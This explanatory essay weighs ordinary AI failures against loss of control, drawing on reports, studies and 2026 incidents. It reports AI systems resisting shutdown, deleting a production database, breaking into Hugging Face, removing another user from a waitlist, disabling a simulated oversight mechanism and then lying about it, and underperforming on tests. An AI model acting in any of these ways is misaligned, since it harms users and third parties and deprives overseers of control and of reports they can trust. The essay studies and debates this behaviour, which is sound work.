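# Ordinary AI failures versus loss of control: which harms are likelier and which should come first

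## What the two kinds of scenario mean

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to divide over two kinds of harm: ordinary failures and loss of control. Ordinary failures are harms from software that breaks, advice that people should not have trusted, and institutions that AI distorts. In a loss of control, capable AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, perhaps permanently. Researchers, companies and governments disagree over which is likelier, which is worse, and which should get attention and money first.

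An ordinary failure happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and broad access permissions let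 the tool reach from a test environment into the live one.

The other case is a laboratory experiment discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs and went on solving problems. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% or less in two of them but was still 72% in the third, xAI's Grok 4.

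Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. Nothing harmful was at stake in the task, the evidence came from one task in one study, the resistance came largely from a single model, and later work by researchers at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by making the shutdown request clearer. The episode is far from a case of a machine that nobody can switch off, although the point about a single model holds only for the runs with the added instruction. Without that instruction, three strong models resisted at similar rates.

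### Ordinary failure

An ordinary failure is harm from AI that is unreliable, wrongly trusted or badly used, but that people can still stop or correct. Such failures, which some writers call banal or mundane, fall into three groups.

System failures come from poor reliability. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is able to do, as distinct from its best or average performance. A model can pass a medical examination and still give a patient a dangerous answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists documented cases such as a nonexistent discount fare for bereaved passengers and legal briefs that cite made-up court rulings. The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. An agent's mistake can do damage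 before anyone has a chance to check it.

It is often hard to tell how much of a system failure the AI caused. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agent chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the event user error. Fortune (2026) adds that internal Amazon documents had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared from one document before a meeting. The agent's decision and the misconfigured controls could both have contributed to the outage. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for one that a complex, tightly linked system will eventually produce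 even when well managed. In such a system, there may be no useful way to assign fault to a single part.

Misplaced trust and mistrust make up another family. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which matters because the output can be wrong in ways a layperson will not notice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Mistrust also causes harm through the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when people know fakes are easy to make. For example, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording of themselves as a forgery.

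The remaining family is institutional corruption, which is influence, often legal, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens the trust it needs. For example, a regulator might break no rule but still stop doing its job if it came to rely on an AI company for its technical understanding of that company. Pressure can also come from outside the institution. A November 2023 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future warned of con artists, sales bots and social media manipulators working at a scale that institutions had never had to withstand.

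### Loss of control

In a loss of control, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is very costly or impossible. The takeover scenario is the overt form, in which AI systems seize power. Bengio and colleagues say that in severe cases, the systems must have capabilities that could defeat human oversight, be inclined to use them that way, and be deployed where they have the access to do harm. In February 2026, before that summer's agent incidents, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind and reported that experts disagreed widely about the future.

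A system could have the harmful propensity because a person deliberately directs it to undermine control. The more common worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a computer game. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to play the game well but to pursue the wrong goal.

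People disagree about where ordinary AI failures end and loss of control begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ even on whether control must be hard to regain. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would cover the loss of PocketOS's database. Losses of control are already common under a definition that broad, but nobody has yet recorded one that meets a strict definition. Some of the disagreement about how likely loss of control is therefore comes from differing definitions.

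### What the "Terminator" label gets wrong

Critics and headline writers often call the takeover scenario "Terminator" or "Skynet", after the films in which a military computer network turns robots on humanity. These labels misdescribe the argument serious proponents make.

Robots are the easiest part of the loss-of-control scenario to drop. Butterick, in *Domination*, points out that humanoid soldiers would be a wasteful way for an artificial intelligence to fight, and coins the phrase "Skynet fallacy" for forecasting from stories designed to look good on screen. He finds HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more believable because it has only the ship's systems and its powers of persuasion to work with. *AI risk summary published in The Conversation* similarly complains that the film monster has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the feature that ought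 to worry people.

Malice is also unnecessary. The usual argument, which Thorstad sets out in order to criticise it, is that a system has a better chance of achieving almost any goal if it stays switched on. A system that pursues goals competently will therefore tend to avoid being shut down, whether its goal is curing a disease or making paper clips, even if it has no hatred of people. Consciousness is unnecessary too. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leave open whether the system feels anything. Live Science's headline had the PocketOS agent "confess", but that word didn't help explain how the data disappeared.

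None of this shows that the argument is sound. Thorstad objects that a system may have many goals, and that respecting human wishes could be one of them and outweigh staying switched on. He adds that a catastrophe for humanity would wreck many goals, so the argument needs a further premise about what the system values. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) dismissed the paper-clip story as science fiction because AI applications then carried out specific tasks and could not plan by setting subgoals. That objection applies less to the agents of 2026 than it did to the chatbots of 2023.

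### How the argument developed

Worry about losing control of machines goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, but the present dispute took shape in May 2023. That month the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June the journal Nature responded with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that such talk fuels an international race and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the conversation. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) attacked the editorial in July. Two rival essays appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasts that AI systems may escape human control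 within a few years, while in *AI as Normal Technology* the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change that people can steer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, as the evaluation group METR described in August. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

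### Four claims that come bundled together

People who put ordinary failures first may be claiming that these harms are more likely than loss of control, that they come sooner, that they are worse in total, or that they deserve priority. Often they claim all four at once. The Imagining the Digital Future essay compares fear of runaway AI to worrying about an asteroid while a wildfire approaches the house. The fire is nearer and more likely, and the householder should deal with it, but the comparison leaves out that an asteroid would do far more damage.

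Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same bundling in an older dispute between researchers on "near-term" and "long-term" issues. They separated four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. As an example of the confusion caused by bundling these questions, they cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom by using a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni had addressed timing, but the disagreement was mostly about importance and whether work done now would help.

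One harm can be more likely than another and still happen later. The Scientific American essay predicts that people will gradually lose the ability to make the judgements they hand to algorithms. Someone could think that outcome almost certain but expect it to take forty years, by which time a much less likely disaster might already have happened. Ordinary failures have in fact come first, but a person can accept that and still believe that loss of control is probable later.

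Expected harm depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. To use invented figures, if ordinary failures were certain to kill 1,000 people a year for fifty years, they would kill 50,000. If a loss of control would kill a billion people, its expected toll would be a million deaths if it had a one in 1,000 chance of happening in that time, and 10,000 if the chance were one in 100,000. Ordinary failures are likelier and sooner in both cases, but their expected toll is higher only if the chance of losing control is one in 100,000. There is no agreed figure for that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor call this sort of risk speculative, meaning that its true size may be zero and that research could settle the matter.

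Priority also depends on what people can do. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem he didn't see how anyone could work on productively when nobody has set foot there. His argument would hold even if the eventual harm were enormous, because it concerns whether work on the problem would be useful. On the other side, *Nature and the machines* criticizes the journal for never considering the consequences of being wrong. Those consequences can justify precautions against an unlikely harm, just as homeowners buy insurance against fires they don't expect.

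Some policies may help against both kinds of harm by building resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep working. Nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, make most sense to people who think a single capable system could do irreparable damage. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that extinction risks and present harms both deserve discussion, a view that is easier to accept for public debate than for a fixed research budget.

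### Kind of cause and size of effect

Stix and colleagues grade an event by its severity and by how hard it is to interrupt, whatever its cause. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. The cause may be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault that doesn't come from a misaligned goal. They expect such faults to continue even if somebody solves the alignment problem. The two labels also obscure this separation of cause and severity, because they encourage the assumption that ordinary causes have modest effects and exotic causes have terrible ones.

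A commonplace fault can have a catastrophic effect. The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity* argues that AI is likelier to go wrong through incompetence than malice, and imagines an AI in control of the United States' Cold War nuclear arsenal. If a warning system wired to such an arsenal mistook a harmless signal for incoming missiles, the error would be as ordinary as misreading a photograph, but it could start a nuclear war. On a smaller scale, Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* treats the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 1,000 points within minutes, as a blunder by trading software. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* cites the same crash as evidence that the alignment problem is already here, because systems faithfully pursued objectives that had seemed reasonable. The crash fits either description.

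A failure can also have the kind of cause that belongs with loss of control but only an ordinary effect. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, some models worked around an attempt to stop them and solved a few more maths problems as a result. The effect was ordinary because the researchers could end the test whenever they liked. Stix and colleagues would class anything so easily contained as a deviation at most.

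Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that control has levels. A company whose AI agent ignores an instruction for an hour has lost control of a task but not of its business. They also argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. If the software that runs a country's food supply failed badly and for long enough, its citizens would be unable to secure food. A catastrophe can also result from many smaller harms that build on one another. This is called accumulative risk, and a person can take it seriously while thinking a machine takeover absurd.

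## The case that ordinary failures are the likelier harm

The fullest argument that ordinary failures are more likely than a loss of control is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with other major technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to become far more advanced than it is today. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that will determine its own future. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities.

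Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of risk on a distinction between capability, what a system can do, and power, its ability to change the world around it. People who fear a loss of control tend to assume that very capable systems will acquire power whatever anyone does. That leaves alignment, making a system pursue the aims people intend, as the main protection. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power, because people decide what AI systems are allowed to control.

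### How the argument works

Organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

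Use also grows slowly where less is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, and Narayanan acknowledged in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that programmers have since taken up AI agents quickly. But he argued that firms had barely begun the slowest stage, reorganising their work around the technology. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around it.

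The pace of adoption matters for safety because, on this view, AI does harm when people deploy it, not while they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor restated the point in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A gradual rollout gives people time to notice failures and respond, as regulators did when they curbed automated trading after the flash crash of 2010. Slow adoption does not reduce the danger from criminals, though. Kapoor and Narayanan note in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to change its habits. The danger from attackers depends on whether a new capability helps attack more than defence.

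Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give an AI system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work, so a system that lacks common sense should fail while it can do little damage. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a much earlier stage, when somebody sends a robot to the shop for paper clips and tells it to be as quick as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

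A bad system that did get through would still face the controls that institutions put around important decisions. Engineers can borrow many of these from older fields. They can limit a system's access to what its task requires (least privilege), make its actions reversible, or have operations stop automatically when something crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would make it hard for a system to persuade its overseers to let it past these controls. Persuading someone to give a small sum to charity would not count against that prediction, because people often give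 such sums anyway.

The PocketOS deletion shows both the strength and the weakness of this step. Ordinary engineering would have prevented or limited the damage, but the company was running a live business without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to correct much of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber were more aggressive, and Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla had also been aggressive, but its outcome was still unclear when they wrote. They say the market failed with social media. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety.

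### The harms they rank above catastrophe

If people keep control of AI, most of the serious harm will come from what they choose to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched bias and discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality and concentrated power. They also list the erosion of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation even though people never lost control of the machines. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

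Narayanan and Kapoor say that these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones *if* AI is normal technology, so their list of harms cannot also serve as evidence that it is. The list is also not a forecast of which harms will arrive. Their 2025 guide points out that many people had predicted imminent AI manipulation of elections, which had not happened, while most observers failed to foresee the "AI psychosis" linked to flattering chatbots.

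In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan discusses some writers' worry that AI systems that own companies and hire and fire staff might be misaligned. He argues that such a world would be a disaster for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He therefore looks first at people's choices, since he thinks the mistake would be to let that world come about at all.

### What makes a risk "speculative"

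Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge that further research might close. The asteroid YR4 shows this kind of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless somebody intervened, the asteroid was either going to hit or miss, so the real odds were 100% or zero. The 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, which no measurement could reveal.

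The asteroid was therefore a speculative risk, unlike nuclear war, because research could show that the risk was zero. They also class catastrophic misalignment as speculative because it rests on assumptions about how AI systems work and how organisations use them, which may prove false.

On this definition, a speculative risk can be large, and its true probability could turn out to be 100%. It is also doubtful that misalignment belongs so clearly in the same category as the asteroid. Astronomers could work out YR4's path years before any collision, but it is much less clear what observation would show that a future AI system poses no danger. Part of the uncertainty is about what companies and governments will decide to do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. To that extent, the risk resembles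 nuclear war, and more research on AI systems would not remove that part of the uncertainty.

### The exceptions they allow

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a large omission for a claim about which harms are most likely. Armed forces control some of the most dangerous equipment, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may cut short the slow testing the argument relies on. The case for ordinary failures therefore covers only civilian AI and excludes even ordinary faults in military systems, such as a false alarm in a nuclear warning system.

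Another exception is a company so large that its mistakes affect everyone. If one firm's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a malfunction could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the firm's later bankruptcy would not undo the damage. This would still be an ordinary failure, because it would not require a misaligned system. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the concentration of power as the underlying problem.

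Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that a fairly obscure company might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. In 2025 they dealt with this under misalignment and relied on defences elsewhere, such as better cybersecurity, to contain it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in that answer, because it happened during testing, before the safeguards that come with gradual adoption applied. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

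In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. A year later, they described control as an unsolved problem that urgently needs investment, though they still thought investment would let control keep pace with AI's abilities.

Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with past patterns, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He doubts that this alone would transform the world, because most obstacles to using AI lie outside the laboratory. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who wrote a rebuttal, regards self-improvement as a central point of disagreement.

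### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published in September 2026, reaches a similar conclusion but takes a dimmer view of the technology. Its author, a former physicist who helped set up the University of Surrey's institute for people-centred AI, first argues that in most scenarios an AI would stop if people cut off its power, cooling or network. He adds that a real superintelligence might see that it depended on people and leave them alone. This second argument is the weak part of the essay, since a system that understood its dependence might just as well wait to act against people until it no longer needed them.

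His argument is stronger when he turns to the systems he thinks should worry people most, "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" that have been connected to critical infrastructure. They could cause harm by accident because they lack the understanding to avoid it. He expects a similar mistake in the economy, where executives impressed by a demonstration may dismiss experienced staff long before AI can replace them. He suspects the political turning point will resemble the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software spread out of control and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But he thinks the most likely outcome is a "great disappointment", in which advanced AI costs too much and does too little to continue on its present course. His greatest fear is that people will then give up on AI altogether, including specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts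 protein structures.

The November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future was one of more than 150 replies to a question about how AI would change life by 2040. Its writer imagines institutions overwhelmed by AI agents with convincing voices that could deal with most of society's basic bureaucracies automatically. An office that relies on the effort of a phone call to limit demand could receive more requests than it can handle. Each agent would also pursue its own user's goal, leaving other people to bear any harm. The writer doubts that a rogue AI could do anything that some rogue person would not try first, and proposes new institutions like those societies built during industrialisation.

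These arguments can't simply be added together, because their premises conflict. The 2023 writer thinks existing institutions are close to failing, while Narayanan and Kapoor count on many of the same institutions to slow AI and keep it under control. The gap has narrowed somewhat. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that years of accumulated vetoes and procedure have hampered the US government, and that it has done little to prepare for AI risks.

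The sources also disagree about how carefully companies will adopt AI. The Live Science author expects them to trust it too early, and uses the paper-clip machine as an example of what a narrow system might do if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor think careful adoption would screen out such a machine. Narayanan accepts that many firms have rushed to automate, and says they are now discovering the costs and legal liabilities. Firms may well learn from such mistakes, but how much harm they do first depends on what they have connected the system to.

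The widest disagreement is over how much AI will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, so their argument does not depend on AI being a disappointment. They warned readers not to treat the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 as support for their view. A very capable and profitable AI would be evidence against the Live Science forecast but not against most of theirs.

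### Does good behaviour in small jobs predict behaviour in large ones?

Much of the case depends on low-stakes work revealing which systems are unsafe, as it often does with clumsy or over-literal ones. In Australia, a user asked an AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and reportedly removed another member from the waiting list while trying to move its user up, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). The incident closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the robot sent out for paper clips, and a low-stakes task revealed the fault, as they would predict. But their example also assumes that bad behaviour leads to immediate redesign. Here the person harmed had no part in the booking, and a customer who gets a place in the class has little reason to complain.

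A system can also pass its early tests legitimately and fail later because conditions have changed, as Epic's sepsis tool did. The tool is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor because it helps explain why hospitals should be slow to adopt AI but also shows that a good test record can mislead them.

Rare faults are harder still to catch. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every 1,000 jobs. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 trial jobs without one, but if its owner then gives it 100,000 jobs, it will make about 100 such mistakes. Narayanan's measurements suggest that this problem will not disappear as models become more capable. In his keynote he reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over roughly two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that, for now, an agent can combine any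 two of general-purpose use, automation and high-stakes work, but not all three. This is good advice, but companies don't have to follow it.

The most serious objection is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use but turns harmful once it has enough power. The low-stakes stage could make this problem worse. Each round of tests would remove the systems that misbehave openly and keep the ones that only appear safe, and people would then give those systems more responsibility because of their clean records. The paper-clip errand doesn't answer this objection, because a system capable of deceiving its makers would not steal from the shop.

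Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an important engineering problem and say that developers already test for it as a standard part of safety evaluation. Better AI helps to detect deception as well as to practise it. Developers can also examine the inside of a model, an advantage they would not have with a human liar, although its value depends on how well they learn to interpret what they find. Controls outside the model, such as denying an agent access to a bank's payment system, do not depend on the model being honest.

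The events of 2026 fit this answer so far. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the rogue agents were bad at hiding their traces and were discovered while still far from causing serious harm. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes a less reassuring view from Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. She warns that later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and that companies could paper over the problem, so the next warning may not be as clear. Both sides would expect agents at this stage to be clumsy and get caught. They disagree about whether detection will improve as fast as concealment, and one summer's incidents cannot settle that.

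If detection does fall behind, the argument depends on the outer controls, which work only where companies install them. In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had not used them.

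## The case that loss of control deserves attention now

People who put loss of control first doubt that outer controls will hold for long, even where companies install them. They argue that developers cannot fully choose the goals an AI system learns, and that staying in operation and gaining resources will often help the system achieve those goals, whatever they are. AI systems are quickly getting better at acting on their own, and competition pushes companies and governments to hand them more work. Some failures could be impossible to undo, so it is unsafe to wait for a record of accidents before preparing. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

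### The argument, step by step

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and reward the outputs they want, rather than writing in goals line by line. A system may learn a different goal from the one they intended, as the coin-collecting agent did. The reward can also be a poor substitute for what people want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. They also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the reward. Researchers have produced both kinds of error in working systems, so this step of the argument has good support. It is less clear that a system would learn a goal that is dangerous as well as unintended.

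The usual argument about shutdown also applies to resources. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision help with almost any large task, so a system might seek them even if its goal seemed harmless. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This evidence is weaker because the instruction comes close to telling the models to break rules.

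The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, also reports that existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). But it gives this as an example of what can happen when people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. AI systems can evidently resist oversight and gather resources under some conditions. It is still conjecture that they would do so for nearly any goal, and strongly enough to override a competing goal of respecting people's wishes.

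Researchers have measured rising capability better than any other step. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a person under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. They still judged that agents lost track of longer tasks and could not operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require. Their evidence ended in December 2025 and is already out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, but only half the time, which is not reliable work. A system that fails half of its two-day jobs would struggle to carry out a long secret operation, in which one mistake could expose it.

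The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply's central prediction is much faster growth. In mid-2025, the group expected AI systems to start improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single breakthrough moment. The group agrees, but points out that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

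Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast companies could test them on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows how inefficiently AI learned from experience, and later systems may learn more efficiently. That is a fair point about what is possible, although teenagers have already spent years moving around in the physical world before their first lesson. Neither side's examples show when, or whether, runaway self-improvement will begin.

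The damage an AI system can do depends on where people put it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up copies of itself, an opportunity a customer-service chatbot doesn't have. Competition matters because companies in a race are reluctant to spend the time and money needed to restrict an agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not accept excessive risks to stay ahead of competitors, according to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

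Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the market punishes poorly controlled AI, as it did with self-driving cars. But customers can only punish failures they see, and some of the most important uses are inside the AI companies, where customers can't see them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to check this oversight. There is therefore good evidence of pressure to hand over more work to AI, but it is harder to predict how far companies will give in to it.

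Finally, some failures could be irreversible. An AI system that had spread to computers it was not authorized to use would be harder to recall than a faulty car. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, a group of misaligned agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Rai reports that Amodei imagined them using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

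This is a forecast, and humanity could survive even if it came true. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that permanently losing control of some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic. The case for acting early rests mostly on logic, since an irreversible catastrophe can't leave a track record to learn from. But governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma".

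### How much is measurement and how much is prediction

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some who thought it implausible, some who thought it likely, and others who gave it a modest chance but thought its severity warranted attention. The 2026 edition adds that experts also disagree about which capabilities a system would need, and at what level. The candidates it lists include deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested, and making copies of itself. AI systems in 2025 showed some of these abilities in laboratories but often failed in basic ways. For example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

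Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe assessing the risk of losing control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can test an AI system for particular abilities, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to another machine, and vary the task, tools and budget to see when the behaviour appears. But they can only predict whether a future system could combine these abilities outside the laboratory, over a long period and against people trying to stop it. In July 2026 the group still considered current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. However, it cited the *International AI Safety Report* for that judgement and had met in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

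Experiments may also become less informative as AI improves. The evaluation group Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not offer reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. In other experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models did worse on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. These findings make good behaviour in a test less reassuring, but they don't justify treating every good result as a sign of concealment, because then no result could count as evidence against concealment.

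Some claims that loss of control has already happened rely on a looser definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also gives a UN scientific panel's definition, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition does not require the loss to be permanent or hard to reverse, so Russell could be right about the events of 2026 without showing that a lasting loss of control is close.

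### Fast adoption with little caution

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow adoption on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and staff training to install a sepsis-prediction tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

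Its example of carelessness is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after its makers told it to avoid political correctness, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it offline briefly and then restored it. Grok already had a huge audience when it failed, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's paper-clip robot, which failed on a minor errand.

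Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people use AI, but only for a small share of their working hours. The AI Futures Project considers time a poor measure, since an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. But neither the number of users nor the hours they spend shows how much AI systems do without a person's approval, which matters most for loss of control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. The surveys support the claim that adoption is fast and often bypasses institutions, but they are weaker evidence that people have handed over important decisions.

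The AI Futures Project also thinks hospitals and courts matter less than AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation in doing so. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so it doesn't address the point about armed forces.

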